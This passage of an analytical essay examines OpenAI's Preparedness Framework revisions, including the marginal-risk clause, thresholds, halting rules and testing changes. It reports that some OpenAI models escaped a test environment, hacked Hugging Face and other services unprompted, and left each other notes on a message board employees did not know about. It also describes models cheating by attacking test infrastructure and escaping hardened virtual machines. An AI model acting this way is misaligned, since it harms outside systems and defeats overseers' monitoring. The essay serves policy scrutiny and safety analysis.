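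By 2026, OpenAI had written in a cybersecurity action plan that advanced capabilities were unlikely to stay with a few leading American labs for long, because techniques spread and competitors adapt. This is a central premise of the marginal-risk argument, and a company could use it to justify weaker safeguards. OpenAI instead argued for giving trusted defenders better tools. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described a brief "defender's window" in which people could find and fix security flaws before attackers gained the same abilities.

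In August 2026 Constantin reported that OpenAI had also put its largest planned training run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of preparing for the same capabilities to arrive elsewhere. OpenAI's own model had just broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so OpenAI had strong reasons to be careful whatever its competitors did. The clause would face a better test if a competitor sold a model as capable as Astra with few safeguards and OpenAI was losing customers to it.

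Altman promised earlier releases after DeepSeek's R1 came out, so competition can affect OpenAI's timetable without any formal change to the safeguards it requires. Section 4.3 does not cover decisions to release sooner or spend less time on tests.

### The November 2026 proposal for shared limits

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different way to deal with careless competitors. Pachocki called for industry-wide limits on AI development, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expanded on the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

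Under the proposal, the limits should change over time and could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A lab should also have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman wrote that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They argued that cautious labs need shared rules to avoid falling behind, and said OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

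The marginal-risk clause requires OpenAI to compare safeguards that it may not be able to see. Labs could fairly easily compare their models on perplexity, which OpenAI wants to use to measure progress, by testing them on the same text. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

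However, perplexity measures general capability, not any particular danger. Two models with the same perplexity may differ greatly in their ability to carry out a cyberattack because one was trained more on such tasks or has better tools. A limit based on perplexity alone could miss such differences, much as the old testing rule based on effective compute could miss gains from reasoning models.

In the example of the three companies, an agreement would solve the problem only if Cedar joined it and kept to it. As Constantin pointed out, Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, choose anyone to check compliance, or say what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That fairly describes what OpenAI has committed to so far, but it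 is a little harsh on the principle that labs should have to demonstrate safeguards at each threshold, which would extend something like OpenAI's own rules to its competitors.

OpenAI had been moving toward this position for at least a year. Its *AI progress and recommendations*, published in November 2025, asked the leading labs to agree on shared safety principles. Rediff (2025) quoted its call for "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics" from the same period. OpenAI's *Our principles* anticipates periods when the company will have to work with governments and other labs to solve serious safety problems before going further. In its later paper on democratic governance, OpenAI wanted governments to change the labs' incentives and make monitoring easier, so it did not expect a voluntary agreement to be enough.

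The proposal does not replace the marginal-risk clause. OpenAI has not said it would give up the right to adjust its safeguards, and by early December it had not published its planned rewrite of the framework, which is to involve outside organizations. Any agreement among the labs would have to settle whether one lab's violation releases the others from their promises. If it does, the least careful lab could still lead the others to weaken their safeguards.

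### Why OpenAI added the clause

The clause's wording is the best evidence for the rivalry explanation. No other change in the revision depends so directly on what a competitor does, and the clause would let OpenAI keep selling a model with fewer safeguards when a rival did the same. The timing fits too, since DeepSeek, xAI and Google had all released strong models in the three months before the revision. OpenAI's later conduct supports the explanation less, because the company has not publicly used the clause. OpenAI may have added it as a precaution, hoping not to need it.

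Internal rethinking also played a part. The old rule could have blocked a release that added almost no danger, and a careful designer might want to correct this even without commercial pressure. Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's and Meta's policies already took other developers' conduct or products into account in some form. But OpenAI described no case in which the old rule had blocked such a release, and all its models had been below the level where that could happen. The clearest sign of the thinking behind the clause is the condition that OpenAI stay more protective than the competitor. A calculation of marginal risk alone would not require this, so the company must also have considered how others would react to its decisions.

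The federal government's retreat from AI regulation may have made the clause more useful. If a law required every developer to have strong safeguards, OpenAI could ask regulators to act against a careless competitor and would have less reason to weaken its own safeguards. By April 2025, OpenAI had little hope of such a federal law. But it was also lobbying against state rules, which helped prevent some of the common requirements that would have made the clause less necessary. Those requirements would still have done little about models that DeepSeek trained in China and let anyone download.

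OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under California and European Union laws, has no clause about competitors. Under that framework, OpenAI must add further protections before releasing a model whose residual risks are above acceptable levels. One would expect this difference if the Preparedness Framework's clause was a response to the lack of common rules, though regulators might also have objected to such a clause. When OpenAI announced the new document in May 2026, it called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks and left that framework's marginal-risk clause in place.

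## The new rules for releasing models and for halting development

The marginal-risk clause lets OpenAI weaken a requirement, so its importance depends on how strict that requirement was. OpenAI rewrote its ordinary rules for release and development in the same revision, and since July 2025 it has applied them to several models, including one it rated Critical.

### From a score to a judgment about safeguards

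Under the 2023 framework, mitigations could lower a model's score from "high" to "medium", the highest score at which OpenAI allowed release. In the 2025 version, safeguards do not change a model's capability rating, but OpenAI may release a model rated High once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, after previously ruling out anything above "medium". This comparison makes the change look larger than it was, because the old limit applied to a model's risk with mitigations, while the new rating describes its risk without them. The same model with the same protections might pass under both rules. The biggest change is in how OpenAI decides whether the protections are good enough.

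In its change log, OpenAI called rerunning the capability tests on the protected model a "flawed approach", but did not explain the flaw. For example, suppose a model answers 90 out of 100 dangerous biology questions correctly, then only 3 when it is tested again after OpenAI trains it to refuse. The model still has the knowledge, and anyone who finds a working jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the refusals) can reach most of it. The second test mainly measures how good the testers were at finding jailbreaks, and an attacker may find one they missed.

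The old method also did not account for some useful safeguards. If OpenAI bans suspicious accounts and checks customers' identities, fewer dangerous people can use the model, but it still answers 90 questions in laboratory tests.

Under the 2025 version, OpenAI lists the ways a release could lead to severe harm and chooses safeguards for each. It then decides how to measure each safeguard and what result to require. For human misuse, it accepts one or more of three arguments: that users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring stops them before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. Its suggested measurements include how much effort expert attackers need to get past the model's refusals, how quickly OpenAI fixes a known jailbreak, and how often testers can open new accounts without detection.

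These measurements are more informative than a repeated exam, and Stein-Perlman found the new structure "more sensible" than the old one. But in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman objected that the parts on safeguards barely specify the level of assurance OpenAI needs, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI must set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but it chooses the threshold itself. For example, the framework does not specify whether it is enough for a model's refusals to withstand expert attackers for 4, 40 or 400 hours.

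The old rule measured risk poorly but set a fairly clear limit. A "medium" model could help existing experts make a known biological weapon, but not biology undergraduates. If an outsider had shown that a released model helped undergraduates, OpenAI would plainly have missed its own standard. Under the new rule, the same finding would show that a safeguard had failed, but OpenAI could answer that it had honestly judged its safeguards sufficient. It promised to review them if they stop working as expected, which is useful but easier to satisfy than the old limit.

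OpenAI promised only to include "information about safeguards". It could have promised to publish the number it chose for each safeguard, even though it can reasonably argue that no single number suits both an identity check and a refusal.

### The old and new thresholds

Both rules depend on where OpenAI sets its capability thresholds. Raising a threshold loosens the policy, because a more capable model can stay below it. The table compares OpenAI's 2023 and 2025 wording. The cybersecurity rows mention zero-day exploits, which are attacks that use a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about.

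| Threshold | 2023 version | 2025 version | Easier or harder to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Someone with basic training can create a known threat, or an expert can develop a new one | Someone with basic training can create a known threat, compared with what the tools of 2021 allowed | Harder: the trigger for experts is gone |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical | Anyone can create a known threat; an expert can develop a highly dangerous new one; or the model can complete the whole process with laboratory equipment | Only the second and third of these | Harder: the trigger for "anyone" is gone |
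| Cybersecurity, High | The model develops valuable exploits against hardened targets by itself, or carries out an attack from a detailed plan | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | Probably easier |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | The model develops zero-day exploits across "all software projects", or new kinds of attack from a broad goal | The model does so in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or devises new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Easier |
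| Self-improvement, High | The model does open-ended machine-learning work that is a significant step toward improving itself | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Probably harder |
| Self-improvement, Critical | The model does AI research with no human involved | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models five times as fast as in 2024, for several months | Harder |

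OpenAI removed two triggers in biology. A model that helped a virologist develop a new but fairly weak pathogen would have been "high" in 2023, but now falls below both thresholds. OpenAI had called such weak new threats a "leading indicator" of catastrophic ones, against which vaccines may not exist. A model that helped people with no training make a known weapon would have been "critical". It would now be High, so OpenAI would need safeguards before release but would not have to stop development. OpenAI gives no reason for either removal in the change log.

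The fixed comparison with 2021, by contrast, keeps the High threshold from becoming harder to reach as ordinary search engines and older chatbots improve. That would have happened if OpenAI had compared each model with the best tools of the day.

In cybersecurity, the old Critical threshold was almost unreachable if taken literally, because a model would have stayed at "high" if even one software project resisted it. Mowshowitz had argued in 2023, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, that the Critical thresholds seemed too high and that a mistake there could be fatal. OpenAI lowered the cybersecurity threshold, although its description of the danger still mentions exploits "for all software". The new High threshold is harder to compare with the old one because "removes existing bottlenecks" is vague. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman expressed moderate worry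 about the new thresholds, especially for cybersecurity.

For self-improvement, OpenAI replaced a test of what one model can do with a test of how much it speeds up research across the company. The new test is closer to the danger, but part of it would trigger a halt very late. If research ran five times as fast as in 2024 and OpenAI waited three months to confirm this, it would have made about 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it had to stop. OpenAI calls this speedup a "lagging indicator" and pairs it with an earlier one, the superhuman research scientist.

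### What OpenAI must do at Critical

At the Critical level, the 2025 version has nearly the same rule for every Tracked Category. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

The new instruction is stricter than the 2023 rule in that it has no exception for work to make a model safer. It is looser about when the halt ends. The old halt ended when mitigations had brought the danger down to "high", whereas the new one, read literally, ends when OpenAI has "specified" the protections it would need. Elsewhere the framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, so a written plan should not be enough to continue, but a company in a hurry could cite the word "specified" to argue that it is.

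As of April 2025, OpenAI had not written a safeguards standard for the Critical level. The framework's appendix gives examples of safeguards only for the High level. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework "before reaching such a level with any model". It was fair to leave the standard unwritten, since safeguards designed two years early might not have suited the models that eventually needed them. But the halting rule then depended on OpenAI noticing in time that it needed to write the standard.

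OpenAI also dropped the 2023 requirement for "dependable evidence" that a "critical" model would not start critical-level tasks on its own. The company can still offer evidence that the model is aligned, but it can instead argue that its monitoring would catch a misaligned model, or that the model has no way to reach the outside world.

The change log does not mention this removal, and Mowshowitz warned on thezvi that the log was incomplete. OpenAI replaced a short, strict requirement with a longer but less strict discussion.

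### The first models that OpenAI treated as High

In June 2025 OpenAI announced that its models were approaching High capability in biology, and described plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. This was the first release to which it applied the High rules. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice make a biological weapon, but it could not rule this out, so it treated the High threshold as crossed. The company trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests, monitored conversations automatically and banned accounts that broke its usage rules.

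In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document on its legal duties, OpenAI later described this as its practice when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a new threshold. This precaution is stricter than the framework's text, which leaves the decision to "holistic judgment". It also means OpenAI does not have to announce that it sells a product that helps novices make weapons. But outsiders cannot tell from a High rating whether a model is clearly dangerous or its danger is uncertain.

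In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. This led to a dispute over the safeguards against misalignment that the cybersecurity row requires for "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI argued that only a model that also had long-range autonomy needed them, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California law.

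The critics' reading is more straightforward, because the list of required safeguards does not mention autonomy. Autonomy appears only in the neighboring column, which describes how a model might get around OpenAI's controls. OpenAI may well have meant the two columns to be read together, but Stein-Perlman had pointed out the ambiguity in April 2025, and the company had ten months to correct the sentence.

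In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened its safeguards against human attackers with every launch since February. With GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that look for signs of cyber abuse in the model's internal activity, instead of only in what the model writes.

### Astra and the summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI learned that some of its models had broken out of a test environment, where it had reduced their safeguards to measure their hacking ability. OpenAI later wrote that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research systems and Hugging Face's, although no one had told them to attack Hugging Face. The models also hacked four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI staff told a security conference in August that the agents had worked together for months, leaving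 each other notes on a message board that employees did not know about.

OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reported that Pachocki attributed this to the company underestimating the model's abilities. The framework had a similar gap, since its safeguards against misaligned models applied to internal deployment, and a test is arguably not a deployment. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI wrote that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs because it considered these the most dangerous, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

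On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity for a different model, Astra. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted internet access and better protection of the weights. It also began to monitor all of Astra's tool use. Other work on the model continued, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI still planned to release it eventually.

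On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The pause covered its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as were many research projects involving Astra. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. OpenAI did not give the pause's exact dates. In its September account, OpenAI wrote that it had paused this training after the Hugging Face incident to secure its systems, so the pause may have started before the finding on Astra.

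The new monitoring system was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious kind of alert, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Constantin reports that Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

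In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to rewrite the framework, aiming to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and release and to fit the environments in which future models will operate. It also said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. OpenAI was restoring, in a broader form, the kind of requirement it had dropped from the framework in 2025.

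On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run. On 1 September it rated Astra as Critical. In tests by experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. While solving a benchmark based on known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, it found and used two others that no one had reported. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were already good enough for release.

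OpenAI released the model two days later, on 3 September. Only a small group of testers received its most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported. OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue access program. For everyone else, OpenAI combined refusals, classifiers, and monitoring that could stop the model mid-task.

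The published evidence for these safeguards is encouraging but limited. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At a 91.5% refusal rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would get at least one through about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the classifiers and account checks would stop some of them, but the calculation shows why refusals alone could not have been enough.

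OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard hacking exercises with a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised Astra's system card to clarify how this test related to the model's training. OpenAI added that seeing no failures in a test does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

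### Whether OpenAI kept the halting rule

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, but there is no public sign that it stopped entirely. On a strict reading, the rule required a complete halt until a Critical standard existed, and OpenAI had not published one when it made its finding on 7 August.

The framework's section on Critical models also covers models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach that level, and the company's practice was to treat a threshold as crossed when it could not rule that out. So it would not be very convincing for OpenAI to answer that on that date it had only failed to rule out Critical capability, and that it had the safeguards by the time it confirmed the rating.

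A better answer is that OpenAI described stricter controls on the day it announced the finding and paused everything that failed to meet them. On this reading, no work continued without specified safeguards, which is arguably what the rule requires. This answer works only if a list of controls counts as a standard. OpenAI has described in some detail what it did for Astra, but it has not published a general Critical standard that outsiders could use to judge the next such model.

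OpenAI therefore followed the rule's purpose much more closely than its wording. It accepted a real delay, and *Pacing model development* describes "great cost" to its research. But how much of that delay the rule caused is hard to determine. OpenAI had already tightened its controls after the Hugging Face incident, and it told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that specific incident. If Astra had reached Critical when there had been no recent incident, OpenAI might have paused less.

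The expectation that OpenAI would update the framework before any model reached Critical was not met. OpenAI rated and released Astra under the April 2025 text. It had not promised an update, but the expectation of one had made it seem acceptable to leave the Critical standard blank.

In Astra's case, the new rules were probably stricter than the 2023 version about development and looser about release. Under the 2023 version, Astra might have counted only as "high", since no one has shown that it can break into all software, in which case OpenAI could have continued development without a halt. To release it, however, OpenAI would have had to show that the model with its safeguards in place scored "medium" or below, meaning roughly that it only made human attackers more productive. That would have been hard to show for a release to the general public, though perhaps not for a release to a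 few vetted testers.

### The rewrite that has not appeared

OpenAI had not published a new version of the framework by early December 2026. *Safety*, OpenAI's list of safety announcements, has no entries between 7 October and 9 November. The 2025 version commits OpenAI to reviewing the framework at least once a year but does not require the company to publish the review or change anything.

OpenAI has published parts of a replacement separately. On 28 September its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company's long-term aim is a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a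 framework to codify its practices. A safety case could answer Stein-Perlman's objection if OpenAI stated how strong the argument must be.

In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explained how the company had moved training and tests to offline environments and used its strongest models to attack their boundaries. The models found new routes to the internet and ways to escape hardened virtual machines. The work was valuable, but it also shows that such environments are hard to isolate even when a company makes a special effort. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. The 2025 Preparedness Framework deals mainly with releases, so rewriting it along these lines would cover the stage at which the Hugging Face incident happened.

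It is uncertain who will apply the new rules. OpenAI and the Financial Times still disagree about whether the company disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, between the Hugging Face incident and the finding on Astra. TNW pointed out that both agree that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for different risks. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the preparedness work since February, moved to studying self-improving AI systems.

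TNW raised the concern that no single team now sees all the risks together. It also gave the counterargument that risk experts who sit with the engineers may have more influence than a separate team whose warnings others can ignore. The August slowdown is some evidence that the arrangement can work, although OpenAI has not said who decided to slow down.

The reported change would not have violated the framework, because the 2025 version, unlike the 2023 version, does not assign duties to the Preparedness team by name. It assigns the main responsibilities to the Safety Advisory Group and the head of the safety organization. OpenAI's revision had therefore made the team easier to dissolve more than a year before the dispute.

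### What drove the new rules

OpenAI's own rethinking explains much of the new release rule. The company identified a real fault in its old method and replaced that method with one that takes monitoring and identity checks into account.

Flaws in the old method do less to explain why OpenAI dropped its fixed limit on the remaining danger, because it could have changed the method and kept a limit. Commercial reasons are more plausible. In April 2025 OpenAI thought that its models would soon be capable of severe harm, and three months later it released one that it treated as High. The old rule would have required it to reduce the risk from such models to "medium", which might have delayed them or made them less useful. Competition would have made any delay more expensive, though a company with no competitors would also want to sell its best models.

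OpenAI loosened some thresholds and tightened others, which suggests that the revision was not simply a loosening. A company that only wanted to keep pace with its rivals would not have lowered the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. That change helped put Astra in the Critical category and exposed OpenAI to a rule for halting development while it was competing closely with other companies. Rivalry better explains the looser thresholds for biology and self-improvement, but OpenAI said too little about its reasons for us to be confident in that explanation.

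OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is also mixed evidence. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* pointed out that Anthropic had withdrawn its own pause commitment in February, yet OpenAI still slowed Astra's release. The rivalry explanation predicts the opposite. But OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after the first finding, without the updated framework it had expected. Fortune (2026) reported that the company saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so it had a strong interest in getting Astra to customers.

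Government retreat explains little about these rules, because they cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, which officials still cared about in 2025. If the retreat did influence OpenAI, we would expect the company to become stricter when governments pressed again, and the Trump administration was designing a process for testing models before release when OpenAI slowed Astra. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. The timing fits, but OpenAI had also just discovered that its models had been breaking into other companies' systems, which was reason enough to tighten its controls.

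## The changes to testing, audits and safety drills

The rules for releasing models and halting development depend on OpenAI knowing what its models can do. In the same revision, OpenAI changed which versions of a model it tests, when it tests them and who checks the results. It listed some of these changes in its change log, but readers can find the others only by comparing the old and new texts.

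| Duty | 2023 version | 2025 version | In the change log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions to test | The model without mitigations, including copies fine-tuned for each kind of misuse | A version that almost never refuses; fine-tuned copies if OpenAI will release the weights | Only as "more detail" on elicitation |
| When to test | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before each covered release, and at a chosen point in development if forecasts justify it | No |
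| Tests after mitigation | The same tests again | A separate assessment of each safeguard | Yes |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of scores and mitigations | Outside tests if OpenAI considers them warranted and feasible | No |
| Safety drills | At least yearly, as a recommended minimum | No schedule | Yes |
| Reports to the board | Monthly by default | On request | No |

### Automated tests and deep dives

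Under the 2025 version, every covered model goes through "scalable evaluations" before release. These are automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chooses in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. For biological weapons, the tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

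OpenAI puts the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive". This might be a laboratory study, a round of attacks by human experts, or a test by an outside organization.

The slower methods are therefore optional. If a model stays below the indicative thresholds, the group may recommend no further action. Even when automated tests suggest a model is close to Critical, the group decides when to request a deep dive. OpenAI also promised periodic deep dives to check that the automated tests measure the right things, but did not say how often.

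Automated testing works well if the tests are good proxies for real danger. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023), Mowshowitz warned that a company can easily optimize for safety requirements if it treats them as boxes to check. An automated test with a fixed threshold is especially easy to treat that way.

OpenAI widened its testing in some respects. The 2025 version covers powerful agents that OpenAI uses only internally, and existing models if OpenAI significantly changes how people can use them, such as by letting customers fine-tune them.

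Reasoning models had made effective compute a poor measure of danger, but that only partly justifies removing the rule that required tests at each doubling of it. The 2023 version also required tests after a "major algorithmic breakthrough", which reasoning models arguably were, and as often as necessary to catch any non-trivial change in capability. OpenAI could have dropped the doubling rule and kept these broader requirements.

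OpenAI now tests during development only if its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release. If a model is more capable than OpenAI expected, OpenAI might not test it until shortly before release. OpenAI made this kind of mistake in 2026, when it underestimated and did not monitor a model that escaped from its test environment.

### Adler's charge about fine-tuned models

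Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. He wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", Fortune reported. Adler also said that he was happy overall with the update, and that it had probably taken a lot of work and "wasn't strictly required".

Adler was right about most models. OpenAI still calls for fine-tuning when it plans to release a model's weights, since anyone could then fine-tune the model. For other models, it requires testing a version that almost never refuses requests, at the highest settings and with the best available software for helping the model carry out tasks. In the change log, OpenAI describes this as extra detail, so someone who read only the log would not learn that OpenAI had narrowed its fine-tuning requirement.

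Testing a version of a model that rarely refuses can miss abilities that fine-tuning would add. Removing refusals reveals what the model can already do, but fine-tuning it on virology can also make it better at virology. Suppose the indicative threshold on a biology test is 70%, the version that rarely refuses scores 65%, and a copy fine-tuned on laboratory protocols would score 75%. The 2023 framework required OpenAI to make the copy and take its score into account. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI might never make the copy, and the advisory group could conclude that the model is below High.

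The best defense of the change is that tests should match what an attacker could do. OpenAI wrote that its methods should depend on "the level of expected access", and someone who can use a model only through ChatGPT cannot fine-tune it. This reasoning is reasonable for customers, but it doesn't cover a thief who steals the weights and can fine-tune them.

The possibility of theft creates a circular problem, because OpenAI's strictest security requirements apply only to models that reach a threshold. If a model falls below the High threshold, OpenAI does not have to protect its weights to the High standard, even if a thief could modify the model to exceed that threshold. The 2023 version avoided this problem by basing a model's security requirements on the worst known case, including fine-tuned copies.

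A footnote in the 2025 version leaves a similar gap for OpenAI's own products. If OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses a model it has rated below High, the new model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think its capabilities have increased significantly. OpenAI might not notice such an increase if it doesn't test the new model.

### What OpenAI did for its open-weight models

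OpenAI carried out the more demanding test when it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might, to see whether it could reach High capability in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High.

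Outside assessors reviewed the work over several weeks. OpenAI gave them records of the tests and details of the fine-tuning, and changed the final procedure in response to their recommendations. It published a list of the recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others.

OpenAI therefore kept the narrower promise it had made in April. The episode also suggests why it had narrowed the promise. Adversarial fine-tuning takes a lot of time and computing power. OpenAI wrote that few organizations outside the major AI companies had the infrastructure and expertise for such experiments, so it asked the assessors to review its work instead of repeating it. Doing the same for every release would be expensive, but OpenAI had now developed the method and could have promised to use it at least on its most capable closed models.

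For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" model, which answers even harmful requests. A panel of experts tried their own biological scenarios and rated how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert. This test is much more realistic than a multiple-choice exam, though it does not measure what fine-tuning could add.

### From audits to optional outside tests

The 2023 version called for "qualified, independent third-parties" to audit OpenAI's scores and mitigations. They would reproduce the results or review the methods to check that OpenAI had reported its findings accurately.

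The commitment to audits was never very firm. The advisory group decided how often they would happen, with no minimum. In both worked scenarios, an audit took place only if OpenAI could find qualified and effective auditors.

In the 2025 version, OpenAI promised to work with outside evaluators only if it decided that a release warranted deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". It set similar conditions for outside tests of its safeguards. For High models, however, OpenAI still requires third-party auditors to check its security controls regularly.

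An outside evaluation is also a weaker check on OpenAI's honesty than an audit, because an evaluator who gets a worse result than OpenAI may have used a different test. If an auditor repeats OpenAI's own test and gets a very different number, one of them has probably made a mistake.

OpenAI continued to use outside testers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it said it had given them early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for release. It named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, and the American and British government institutes. For GPT-5, testers in biology and cybersecurity received versions with and without safeguards, and several other organizations could read the model's chain of thought. The review of gpt-oss resembled one of the two audits described in the 2023 framework, although OpenAI no longer promised that kind of audit.

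But OpenAI had a lot of control over what these testers could publish. In November 2025 it released excerpts from its contracts, one of which required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their research. Results from unreleased models counted as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that it never made payment depend on the results. METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular all published work after this review. Even so, a company should not have the power to block publication in an independent audit.

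### Drills and reports to the board

In the 2023 version, safety drills were rehearsals for fast-moving emergencies. OpenAI wanted to build "muscle memory" and find out how its staff would respond under pressure from the business or the company's culture. In April 2025 it gave drills lower priority in favor of continuous red-teaming, in which experts attack a model or its safeguards to find weaknesses.

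Red-teaming can show that a monitor misses an attack, while a drill can show whether the person on call knows how to stop a training run and whether a manager will agree to stop it the day before a launch. OpenAI faced a real emergency in July 2026, when it learned that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Afterwards it set time limits for raising alerts and for staff to respond to them. Companies use drills to practice this sort of procedure. Neither version of the framework required OpenAI to publish anything about its drills, so outsiders cannot tell whether it held any.

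OpenAI also dropped the monthly report on risks and forecasts that the Preparedness team had to send to the advisory group, leadership and the board. Under the old rules, the group's chair, leadership or the board could change the schedule, but the board was supposed to receive appropriate documents without asking.

In the 2025 version, OpenAI prepares its reports mainly for releases and sends them to the advisory group. The board's Safety and Security Committee gets "visibility into processes" and can demand more information. The committee therefore has to know what to ask for, which is hardest when a risk is growing between releases.

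Employees now have a formal way to report suspected violations, and OpenAI promised to track and investigate them appropriately. This could partly make up for the weaker reporting if staff know what the company has promised, but the former employee who wrote to Obsolete did not. Under the 2023 version, reports and decisions were supposed to be visible within OpenAI, with some redactions, whereas employees may now request a summary.

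### The reports on testing time and the release of GPT-4.1

On 10 April 2025, five days before the revision, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The newspaper had spoken to eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models from outside, according to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called this "reckless".

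Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Financial Times that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the updated framework and said that OpenAI's practices were still "really rigorous".

The framework is a weak answer to the story because neither version set a minimum time for testing. Automation is a better answer, since a test that runs overnight can replace some work that used to take weeks. But it does little for outside testers who need time to understand an unfamiliar model, and such testers made some of the complaints. The time they get has continued to vary. METR had three weeks for GPT-5 in 2025, and Apollo Research had three days for Astra in 2026.

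OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The release came the day before the revision, when the 2023 version still applied, although CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* called GPT-4.1 the first model since OpenAI announced its changes to testing. The security company SplxAI found that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse.

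That result shows that a model can have safety problems worth reporting even if it isn't at the frontier. The framework's thresholds concern much more serious harm, and the result is not evidence that GPT-4.1 was close to any of them. The revised framework would probably not have led to a system card either, because OpenAI promised to publish its results only for "major deployments" and did not define the term.

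### Whether the yearly review took place

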